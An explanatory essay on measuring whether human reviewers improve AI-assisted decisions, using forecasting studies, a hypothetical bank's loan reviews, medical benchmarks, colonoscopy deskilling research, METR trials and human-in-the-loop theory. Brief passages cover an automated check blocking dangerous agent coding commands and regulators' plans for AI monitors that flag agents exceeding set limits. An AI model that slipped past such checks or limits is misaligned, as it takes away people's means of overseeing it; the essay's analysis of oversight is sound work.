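| Step | Average error | Effect of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast (sales stay as they were last period) | 50% | |
| Statistical forecast | 40% | 10 points better |
| Final forecast, after people's changes | 42% | 2 points worse |

The naive forecast costs almost nothing to produce, so comparing the software with it shows whether the software is worth having. A bank could add a similar line to its own report, such as the results of a simple rule based on income and past repayments.

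Gilliland worked for SAS, which sells forecasting software, but the companies he describes found faults in both software and people. At the consumer-goods maker Newell Rubbermaid, the statistical forecast was 5 points better than the naive one on average, and people's overrides then made it 2 points worse. The average hid variation between products, and a chart showed that the software did considerably worse than the naive forecast for many of them. The mattress maker Tempur-Pedic stopped requiring its salespeople to adjust every forecast and instead challenged them to beat the computer. They then made fewer pointless changes. Cisco put the measure on its senior managers' dashboards. Gilliland warns that small differences may be due to chance.

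Larger studies suggest that planners change far too many forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined over 60,000 forecasts at four companies based in Britain. On average, the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts. One of them, a pharmaceutical company, held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

At three of the companies, planners' changes to the forecasts reduced the average error by only 3.6 percentage points, because increases helped much less than cuts. More than a third of the increases went in the wrong direction, which the researchers attributed to optimism encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. If the planners had been allowed only to lower forecasts, their changes would have reduced the error by more than 20 points.

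When staff at the fourth company, a retailer, raised a forecast, the average error went from 32% to 65%. But the researchers had scored them against the wrong reference standard. The staff were often trying to work out how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than how much the shops would probably sell. A bank could misjudge a loan officer in the same way if it judged refusals only by whether the customer would have repaid, when its policy also told officers to turn down applicants who could repay only by going without essentials.

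*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) later analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Increases were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while cuts typically improved them, especially large cuts. A statistical correction for the planners' biases made their adjusted forecasts more accurate, so a company may be able to keep some of the benefit of human changes and remove some of the harm.

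### Evidence on language models

A language model can read an applicant's letter or a patient's notes, so it has more information than the tools above. But the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues showed that few studies of people working with such models also test the AI alone.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people did 16 to 24 percentage points better when they worked with an AI, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024. The paper calls this synergy, but the figure measures augmentation, the gain over people working alone. A director who sees "synergy" in a vendor's presentation should ask what the gain was measured against.

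The paper's more useful result for a company is that people gained from working with the AI even on problems it could not solve alone. In a second dataset, where people only received the AI's advice, they gained nothing when the AI was wrong. A loan officer with a finished draft is closer to the second situation. The bank might do better if officers could question the model about a file, although the two datasets may differ in other ways.

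Combining separate medical diagnoses from people and language models can improve accuracy. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were significantly more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because the two made different kinds of error that tended to cancel out. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that such gains are well documented when independent judgments are combined statistically, but that it is not well understood when they occur if people interact with the AI's output.

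The bank could use the same idea. Suppose an officer who hasn't seen the model's draft is wrong in 9% of yes-or-no cases and the model in 4%, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 10,000 files, they would disagree on about 1,230 and both be wrong on only 36. The model would be right in about 70% of the disagreements, so a senior officer settling them would have to be right more often than that to improve on the model alone. If the senior officer were right 90% of the time, total errors would fall from the model's 400 to about 160. But officers would have to decide every file from scratch, and the gain would shrink if they and the model found the same files difficult.

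The randomised trials described earlier, in which physicians used ChatGPT, provide little evidence of human added value because the researchers planted the errors. The trials measured how well doctors resist bad advice, not whether a hospital would get better diagnoses from the doctors and the model together than from the model alone.

In Anthropic's test of dangerous coding commands, testers blocked 13.6% and the automated check blocked 89%. Anthropic has not published a result for the two together. If people had reviewed only the commands the check let through and blocked 13.6% of those, they would have stopped about 1.5 more of every 100 dangerous commands. They might do better with fewer requests to read, or worse if the remaining commands are the hardest to recognize.

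### Information the AI lacks, and unusual cases

People should be able to improve on an AI when they have relevant information that it lacks. Angelova and colleagues built a second model that predicted bail judges' decisions from the facts that the risk score used. The successful judges did better than this model, so they were probably using other relevant information. The other judges did worse than the model, which suggests that whatever else they considered harmed their decisions.

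A survey of the judges supports this. The successful ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, and the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court data also show that the less successful judges reacted to irrelevant events. They detained more low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

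All the judges worked mainly from the same kind of written report, so having extra information was not enough. Fildes and colleagues similarly found only weak evidence that sales planners made good use of information the software lacked, and the planners often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. Results were more encouraging in a 2023 study of radiologists by Agarwal and others, cited by Angelova and colleagues. AI predictions made the radiologists more accurate on average only when they also had contextual information.

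A bank can test this predictor on its own officers. When officers override a draft, they could record any fact the model didn't have, such as something they learned by phoning an employer. The bank would then calculate human added value separately for overrides with and without such a fact. Recording these facts takes some discipline. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for their adjustments, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively.

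An unusual case is a less reliable sign that people will improve on AI. The retail experiments support the link, since merchants in both did best with products whose sales were still growing. In the second, Kesavan and colleagues found that the average squared error of forecasts for these products was about 60% lower when merchants could change the forecasts. For established products, the error was almost the same either way. Software has little sales history to learn from when a product is new, but a merchant may know why customers want it.

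However, *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 test by Liu and others on three difficult tasks, with examples that differed from the AI's training data. People and AI together did no better than the AI alone. A case that is new to the AI may be just as new to the reviewer. If the bank's officers can't make sense of a foreign tax return, their review won't help with self-employed applicants who earn money abroad.

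### Stronger reviewers and larger changes

The relative strength of people and AI has the broadest support of any predictor, with evidence from more than 100 experiments. To use it, a company must know how well its reviewers do without the AI, and many companies stop measuring that once the AI is in place. The bank could find out by giving officers a random sample of files with no draft. It should test each type of case separately, since officers who are weaker than the AI overall may still be stronger on one type, and it should repeat the test when the model changes. Job titles are a poor substitute for this test, as the successful judges had no more experience than the rest.

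A reviewer who is weaker than the AI can still add value if their errors differ from the AI's and the company has a good way to settle disagreements, as the diagnosis results suggest. Letting the weaker party have the last word is not a good way to settle them.

The evidence that large changes do better than small ones comes mainly from forecasting. The mathematics would lead one to expect the reverse. Let ε be the error in the machine's forecast and η the change a person makes. The variance of the final error is then

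var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

The person's change adds its own variance, var(η). It reduces the total variance of the error only if it offsets the machine's errors enough that cov(ε, η) is below −½var(η). Kesavan and colleagues calculate that the merchants' changes had a variance of about 2,361, so the covariance had to be below about −1,181. It was about −2,065, and the changes reduced the variance of the error by about 1,768. If the covariance had been only −1,000, the changes would have made the forecasts worse, even though the merchants had some useful information.

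By the same condition, a change as large as the machine's typical error helps only if its correlation with that error is below −0.5. For a change a tenth as large, the correlation only has to be below −0.05. A person therefore needs much less information to make a useful small change, although small changes can never help much.

Fildes and Goodwin found that large changes to forecasts tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made no real difference and sometimes did harm. They think this is because planners make a large change only when they have reliable information, since senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. Planners often make small changes just to show that they have looked at the forecast. If this explanation is right, the improvement comes from good information, and the size of a change is only a sign of it. A bank that told its officers to make only large changes might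 therefore get larger mistakes.

In the forecasting studies, it also mattered whether people raised or lowered a forecast, so the bank should score increases in loan amounts separately from cuts. Overrides of approvals and refusals have no size, but officers could record their own estimate of the chance of default before they see the model's. The bank could then check whether overrides turn out better when the two estimates are far apart.

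## How the comparison shifts as models improve and reviewers lose practice

A measurement of how much human reviewers add applies to one AI model and one group of reviewers at one time. Companies often replace their models, and reviewers who rarely decide cases by themselves may get worse at it. Last year's figure can therefore be wrong today even if it was correct when calculated.

### How a better model can turn a gain into a loss

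In the earlier example, the model got 400 of 10,000 loan decisions wrong. Officers corrected 60% of the wrong drafts and changed about 1.9% of the right ones to wrong ones, so review reduced the number of wrong decisions by 60. Suppose a new version makes only 200 errors and the officers work exactly as before. They would correct 120 errors and introduce about 184, so review would add a net 64 wrong decisions.

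If c is the share of wrong drafts that reviewers correct and s is the share of right drafts they spoil, review stops helping when the AI's error rate falls below

break-even error rate = s ÷ (c + s)

For these officers it is about 3%. They could adapt by trusting the new model more. But if the new model gets 2% of drafts wrong, they would improve on its work only if they spoiled fewer than 1.2% of the right drafts while still catching 60% of the wrong ones.

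That may be difficult, because the remaining errors are probably harder to see. If officers caught only 30% of them, the break-even rate would rise to about 5.9%.

An update can also change the value of review without changing the error rate. The old model made 160 errors in routine cases and 240 in unusual ones, where officers are much better at catching errors. If a new version reversed those two numbers, it would still make 400 errors, but the gain from review would fall from 60 to about 30.

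### Editing answers from older and newer models

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests how well AI models handle medical conversations. It uses 5,000 realistic conversations created with 262 doctors from 60 countries, and OpenAI's own GPT-4.1 scores the answers. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 0.32, and o3 scored 0.60 in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors could improve answers from the September 2024 models by editing them, while doctors who wrote answers without AI scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from o3 and GPT-4.1 scored higher than the doctors' answers.

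The older models had also outscored unaided doctors, and doctors' edits still improved the models' answers. So an AI's lead over doctors doesn't by itself show that review has stopped helping. OpenAI concedes that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies, so the comparison may favour the AI.

HealthBench Professional, a harder successor to HealthBench, compares doctors with newer models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians, while doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's, gives scores of 48.1 for GPT-5.4 outside that workspace, 43.8 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.1 for xAI's Grok 4.2. Whether doctors outperform a hospital's AI therefore depends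 on which product the hospital uses. These scores don't show whether doctors could have improved the AI's answers.

The clearest evidence on how the value people add varies between models comes from office work. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers short professional tasks, and randomly assigned most of them one of 13 models. Experts graded the results from 0 to 7. For the analytical and writing tasks, they also graded what the models produced alone.

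| | AI alone | People with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 3.3 to 3.7 | about 4.3 | +0.6 to +1.0 |
| Strongest models | 5.0 to 6.0 | about 4.3 | −0.7 to −1.7 |

People without AI averaged a grade of 3.5. People with AI got about the same grade whichever model they had, so the value they added fell as the models improved. Merali concludes that people made the best models' work worse. Another possible explanation is that some participants may never have asked the AI to do the whole task, since they had a chatbot to consult rather than a finished draft to review. A loan officer starts from a complete draft, so the loss at a bank could be smaller.

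*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), a study of scientific abstracts, found that editors improved weak passages but tended to make the strongest ones worse. They made about 300 edits per abstract on average, but the final abstracts were no better overall.

### Loss of skill among colonoscopy doctors

The comparison can also shift because reviewers lose practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

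Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off. In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

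With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. A hospital that started measuring only after introducing the AI would have credited it with a gain of about 3 points over the 22.4% found with it off. The hospital would not have known that doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before they had the AI, although the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance.

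The decline may not reflect a loss of skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The biggest drops came at the two centres with the highest initial rates, which may have been unusually high that quarter by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians, and Budzyń and colleagues have since described their study as hypothesis-generating.

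Others dispute whether such a decline would matter. In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be reallocating skill. When a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors practise spotting them less and can give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is unavailable or misleading.

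A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after, a difference that chance could easily explain. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell back to 36.3% after it was withdrawn. Their final rate was not significantly different from their first, and some did very few examinations in the last phase.

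The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them again, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. The Polish situation is closer to that of a bank whose officers see AI drafts every day and then lose the system one morning.

Neither study measured how well doctors catch the AI's mistakes. A loan officer who has become slow at deciding applications from scratch may still notice that the model misread a payslip. Loss of unaided skill is therefore a reason to measure again how much value reviewers add, but it can't replace that measurement.

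### Misjudged gains and missing volunteers

A trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests that reviewers could not reliably say whether they still add value, so asking them would be cheaper than measuring it but less accurate. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

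The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about programmers today. But the participants thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and their estimates were off by almost 40 percentage points. Loan officers might make a different mistake, because they would be judging how much they improve AI's output rather than how much it speeds them up. Respondents to a May 2026 survey thought AI had doubled the value of their work (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier result.

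METR (2026) ran into a second problem when it tried to repeat the trial. The new study began in August 2025 with 57 programmers, including ten from the first study. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures very weak evidence, and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

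Withholding tasks from a trial can greatly reduce the time saving it measures. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. With AI, five of them take four hours and the other five still take ten, so the total falls from 100 hours to 70, a saving of 30%. If the programmer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the total for the remaining six falls from 60 hours to 54, and the trial's measured saving is 10%.

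### Keeping an unaided comparison group

The bank needs some files that officers decide without a draft, and METR's experience shows why it shouldn't rely on volunteers. Software could select one file in twenty at random after the application arrives, and officers couldn't swap it for another. The bank would count every selected file, including those an officer fails to finish, and treat the work as part of the job.

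With 12,000 applications a quarter, this gives 600 unaided decisions. If officers get 9% of them wrong, the margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points, which is small enough to notice a serious decline. If five officers split the decisions equally, each would make only 120, with a margin of about 5 points, so the bank should be careful about ranking the officers.

These files show how well the current officers would cope without the AI, but not how well officers would perform if the bank had never adopted it, because they use the AI on the other nineteen files. To measure that, the bank needs a baseline from before it introduced the AI, which it can't collect later. A branch that never uses the AI is a possible substitute, but its staff and customers may differ. To test whether the AI caused a decline, the bank could have officers work blocks of weeks with and without it, in random order.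 Budzyń and colleagues call for trials of this kind.

Both the model and the officers may have changed since the last measurement, so the bank also needs to measure each change separately. It can keep a few hundred old files with well-established answers and run each new model on them to see how the model has changed. It can give officers the old model's drafts for some of these files to see whether they still catch the errors they used to catch. The bank has to rotate the files because officers may remember them.

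### From "people add nothing" to "remove them"

If human added value has fallen to zero or below, that suggests the company should stop the review. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, makes this case for medicine. It argues that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, doctors who check its work are likely to make the results worse. It predicts that the gap will widen as AI improves and doctors lose skill.

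The essay relies partly on the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, whose averages do point that way. It also concedes that most of the medical evidence comes from simulated cases, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). One of its authors runs an AI health company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, replied that doctors have to be in the loop, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). He argued that few people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them, which may be true but doesn't show that a doctor's review improves the treatment.

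A finding that reviewers add no value does not by itself justify removing them. A measured value of zero with a margin of error of 40 could reflect a useful gain or a real loss. The average can also be zero even if reviewers add value on unusual files, in which case the bank should keep reviewing those files. If officers introduce as many errors as they correct, the bank could try restricting overrides before removing reviewers, for example by allowing an override only when the officer can point to a document that contradicts the draft.

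Reviewers' loss of skill is also a weaker reason to end human review than it looks. If using the AI made the reviewers worse, their poor results are partly due to how the company deployed it, and some unaided practice might restore part of their value at less cost than the company expects. But if repeated measurements show that review lowers accuracy on routine files, the company shouldn't continue it there in the hope that reviewers will improve, because every further month adds wrong decisions.

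The bank can stop an unnecessary review next week, but if it withdraws a review it still needs, it can't quickly rehire officers who have left. It therefore makes sense to withdraw review in stages, starting with a random share of the files where a trial is acceptable, and to keep the officers employed on other work until the results have held through at least one model update.

### Fallback when the AI fails

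Officers who add nothing on an ordinary day may still be the bank's backup when the model goes down or a faulty update forces the bank to switch it off. The bank then needs enough officers as well as skilled ones. It receives about 190 applications per working day. Reviewing them at three minutes each takes under ten hours, but if deciding each one from scratch takes 30 minutes, the total is 95 hours. Five officers who drop everything else for seven hours a day could decide 70, leaving about 120 undecided each day and 1,200 after two weeks.

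A bank can have reviewers and still lack a fallback if its model fails. The bank could return to the previous model version, use a simple rule for small loans or stop accepting new applications for a few days. These options may work better than having loan officers take over, and they weaken the case for keeping review. A hospital emergency department can't stop accepting patients, so it has a much stronger reason to keep its staff able to work without AI.

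The unaided files also keep officers in practice. In an invented example, 2,400 files a year at 27 extra minutes each take 1,080 hours, or $54,000 at $50 an hour. Rebuilding the skill later would take 900 hours of training for each of five officers, or $225,000. The practice would then pay for itself if the bank expected to need the skill at least once in about four years, even before counting the loans it couldn't process while officers retrained. A bank with a reliable backup model might sensibly decide that the practice is too expensive, but it would still want some unaided files for measurement.

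### When to measure again

Some events should trigger a new measurement regardless of the schedule. Erpenbach would also treat several of them as reasons to reopen an approval.

| Event | What may have changed | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version, or new instructions, tools or data around the same model | The number and kind of AI errors | Drafts on which the old and new versions differ, then the first overrides after launch |
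| A new loan product, customer group or file format | The mix of cases and the AI's accuracy on them | The AI-only baseline and overrides for the new cases |
| Many new reviewers, a much higher caseload or a new review procedure | How many errors reviewers correct and introduce | Recent overrides and a seeded-error test |
| A sudden change in overrides, complaints or early missed payments | Possibly the model, the reviewers or the customers | Recent overrides, a sample of approvals and the old test files |

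The first row includes changes around the model because they can affect performance as much as a new version. For example, GPT-5.4 scored about 11 points higher on HealthBench Professional when used in OpenAI's clinician workspace. The Polish centres' caseload is an example of the third row, because a near-doubling of examinations would justify a new measurement even without AI.

The bank can measure again after an update without starting over. Before the new version goes live, the bank can run it silently on 10,000 recent files. If the old and new drafts are identical in 9,700 of them, experts only have to judge the 300 that differ to find out which version makes fewer errors. They still have to judge officers' overrides after launch, because officers may treat the new drafts differently.

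The bank also needs a maximum age for the figure, since reviewers' skills can decline without any obvious event and a vendor may change a model without announcing it. A year is probably too long for a fast-changing language model. A quarterly check of overrides would suit the bank's volume. Its contract with the vendor should require notice of every model change and access to the old version for long enough to compare it with the new one.

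## Reasons for human review that error rates do not capture

A bank could find that its loan officers add nothing to the accuracy of its decisions and still have reasons to keep them. Officers can explain a refusal, answer a complaint, or stop the model when something goes badly wrong. Human added value measures only the accuracy or cost of the results, so it can miss these benefits. But managers can also cite these benefits to defend a review that helps no one.

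### Nine roles for a person in the loop

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without saying what the person is for. They list nine possible roles, only some of which are meant to improve decisions. The last column of this table lists evidence that a company could collect for each role.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Possible evidence |
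|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, adapt a general rule to an unusual case, counter bias | Human added value, overall and for each group of applicants |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Time taken to notice and stop a simulated fault |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | A check that the stated reasons match the real ones |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected with respect | Whether that person could put their case to someone able to act on it |
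| Accountability | Answer for the result | Whether the responsible person had the power, information and time to prevent a failure |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | The sign-off record |
| Friction | Slow the process down | The length of the delay and the harm it prevented |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job | Jobs kept, and what they cost |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Share of customers who complete the process correctly |

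Some of these roles affect accuracy even though a narrow error rate does not capture them. For example, software may calculate the risk of an operation assuming that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can adjust the estimate. An officer may also approve applicants whom the model rates as slightly worse risks because of past discrimination. A company can still count errors in both cases if it has a suitable reference standard.

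The roles also require different powers. Crootof and colleagues point out that someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who gives reasons only needs to understand how the machine reached it. An officer could therefore fail at one job and do the other well. Some roles also have cheaper substitutes. For example, a clearer form may help customers as much as a clerk does.

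People sometimes claim one role when they mean another. Crootof and colleagues note that professionals who want to keep their jobs often argue that they are needed to catch errors. If errors were the concern, a more accurate AI would be another solution, and it might eliminate jobs. Crootof and colleagues also suspect that many people in the loop are stand-ins.

### The case for review that does not improve accuracy

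Crootof and colleagues argue that a court might be right to give a judge a central role in sentencing even if an algorithm could predict reoffending better than any judge, which they call "an immense if". A person facing prison has an interest in an accurate prediction, but also in hearing reasons from someone who has considered their case. This argument is much weaker when software predicts which sewers need maintenance.

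Reasons for a decision are useful even when the decision is correct, because they help the person affected decide whether to accept or contest it. They can also make the decision seem more legitimate. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Martin and Waldman in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, though the source of the data mattered far more.

The dignity argument for human review has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human, while software that makes an important decision about someone treats them as a set of data. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, calls this view of automated decisions "neo-Luddite". In the weak form, the reviewer matters because of what they do, such as listening to someone's circumstances or letting them object. The weak form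 is more useful to a board because somebody can check whether the reviewer did these things.

Customer surveys can't show whether a human reviewer is effective, since a powerless one may reassure people just as much. Johann Laux, who researches human oversight at the University of Oxford, said in a 2026 Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective.

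### How review can protect a flawed system

A central argument against relying on human review is that people trust it too much. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents that require or recommend such oversight, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Green argues that people usually can't provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the promise of it therefore makes it easier for agencies to adopt bad systems.

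One example is a Wisconsin Supreme Court case about COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The court was worried about errors, bias and fairness to defendants, but allowed judges to consult the tool as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a tool must change some sentences to improve sentencing, so one that never does is useless. The judge's discretion did not fix any of the faults that worried the court.

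Green also criticises guidance that treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Such guidance encourages overrides, which may be wrong. If an agency doesn't trust a system without frequent overrides, Green says it should improve the system or stop using it.

Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency would test this oversight first on laypeople and then on the staff who would do the job. The public or a democratically accountable body would then approve or reject the plan. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the algorithm, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

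A bank's board could demand the same evidence before it approves a loan model, but its approval is a poor substitute for the public vote because directors don't answer to the applicants the bank refuses. Green's evidence also supports a high burden of proof more than it supports rejecting human review in general, since people do improve results on some tasks, especially where they are stronger than the AI.

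Green thinks some systems, such as police facial recognition, are unjust no matter how accurate they are or how well people review them, and that effective review would make them harder to oppose. A board therefore has to decide whether the company should use an AI for a given purpose before considering how well people check it.

### Reviewers who take the blame

Review is also supposed to ensure that someone answers for a bad decision, but that may be the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

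Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Managers had ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters. Workers trying to clear a blockage accidentally cut off the flow of water, and the reactor shut down as designed. Then a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "primarily on human error".

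Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But they made wrong decisions because they had wrong information, and they had not designed the control room or delayed the repairs. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly warns against scapegoating reviewers, since the causes of failure are often outside their control.

In a similar case, Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. According to Green, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the police leadership had chosen to use it.

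Crootof and colleagues think it can be fair to hold a reviewer responsible if the reviewer has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A company can check whether its reviewers meet these conditions without waiting for an accident. A loan officer with three minutes per file and no payslip lacks the time and information, so it would be unfair to blame that officer for a missed error.

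Reviewers can also go without credit when things go well. An article on AIhub extends Elish's idea to the routine corrections that prevent most failures. These corrections make the system look reliable, while the workers' part goes unnoticed. Counting corrected errors would show how much of the result is due to the reviewers.

### Accountability without checking every output

Some financial regulators now want firms to keep someone accountable without relying on a person to check every output. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, had questioned such checks. According to another edition of the article, which names IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, instead of the FSB,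 the regulators consider checks on individual outputs inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as they would have before using AI.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, addressed the subject the following month in a speech, *Agents of change* (2026). She said relying on a human in the loop for everything AI agents do was unlikely to be realistic, and spoke of more sophisticated governance and accountability, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. Participants in the industry meetings described in the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) had also said AI agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop.

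In June the FSB (2026) proposed 12 practices to help boards and senior managers of financial institutions adopt AI responsibly. One of them describes six models of oversight, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. For AI agents, the FSB favours a model in the draft in which people set limits on what agents may do instead of approving each action, because reviewing every decision doesn't scale. It expects that as the number of agents grows, firms will need AI monitors to alert people when an agent exceeds its limits. Institutions and individuals would remain accountable. The FSB published its final report in October, according to a Bank of Japan notice.

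Breeden's remark and the FSB draft are mainly about scale, so they are weak evidence against human review where cases are few and each one matters greatly. But they do distinguish checking an output from answering for it, two jobs that a sign-off tends to combine. An executive who chose the model, set the officers' caseload and can switch the system off has far more control than any one officer, so holding that executive responsible is fairer. The executive still needs performance evidence, because nobody can answer for a process's integrity without knowing how often it goes wrong.

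### Testing the argument on a benefit refusal

Suppose a government agency uses an AI to decide claims for disability benefit. The AI makes fewer mistakes alone than when caseworkers check its drafts, but it cannot answer an appeal. It refuses someone's claim. The argument that the agency still owes this person a human review could run as follows:

1. Someone who is refused an important benefit has a right to reasons and a chance to object, even if the refusal is correct.
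2. The AI cannot provide these.
3. Human review provides them.
4. The agency therefore owes the claimant human review, even if review makes its decisions less accurate.

The first premise seems sound, though a critic could reject it by saying that reasons and appeals exist only to prevent mistakes. Crootof and colleagues quote the US Supreme Court saying something similar about the function of legal process. Even if that is so, a claimant who hears that the AI is right 97% of the time still doesn't know whether their own refusal is among the other 3%. They need the reasons to find out, and a chance to object if the reasons are wrong. But the premise doesn't settle how much accuracy the agency should give up.

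The second premise is true here by assumption, but it won't be true of every system. A language model can already write a fluent reply to an appeal, but to answer the appeal it would have to give the real grounds for the refusal, consider new facts and be able to change the decision. Human reviewers can also fail to do this. Crootof and colleagues warn that a person who doesn't understand the AI's grounds can offer little more than a justification made up afterwards.

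The third premise is the weakest. A caseworker who checks a draft before the letter goes out doesn't hear the claimant's objection and may not write the reasons. The first premise supports a different job, in which someone hears objections after a refusal and can reverse the decision.

The difference can be large. In this invented example, the agency decides 10,000 claims and the AI refuses 3,000 of them.

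| | Wrongly refused | Wrongly paid | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, no appeals | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Caseworkers check every draft | 260 | 140 | 400 |
| Caseworkers check only refusals | 140 | 180 | 320 |
| AI decides, officers hear appeals | 100 | 120 | 220 |

When caseworkers check every draft, they correct 100 errors and introduce 200. Some of the new errors are refusals of people the AI would have paid, so 60 more people wrongly go without the benefit. Checking every draft is therefore hard to defend as a way of respecting claimants.

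In the last row, 600 people appeal, including 120 of the 200 whom the AI wrongly refused. Officers reverse the decision for 100 of those 120, and also for 20 people whose refusals were correct. The agency ends up with fewer wrong decisions than the AI makes alone, because the claimants supply facts that the AI didn't have.

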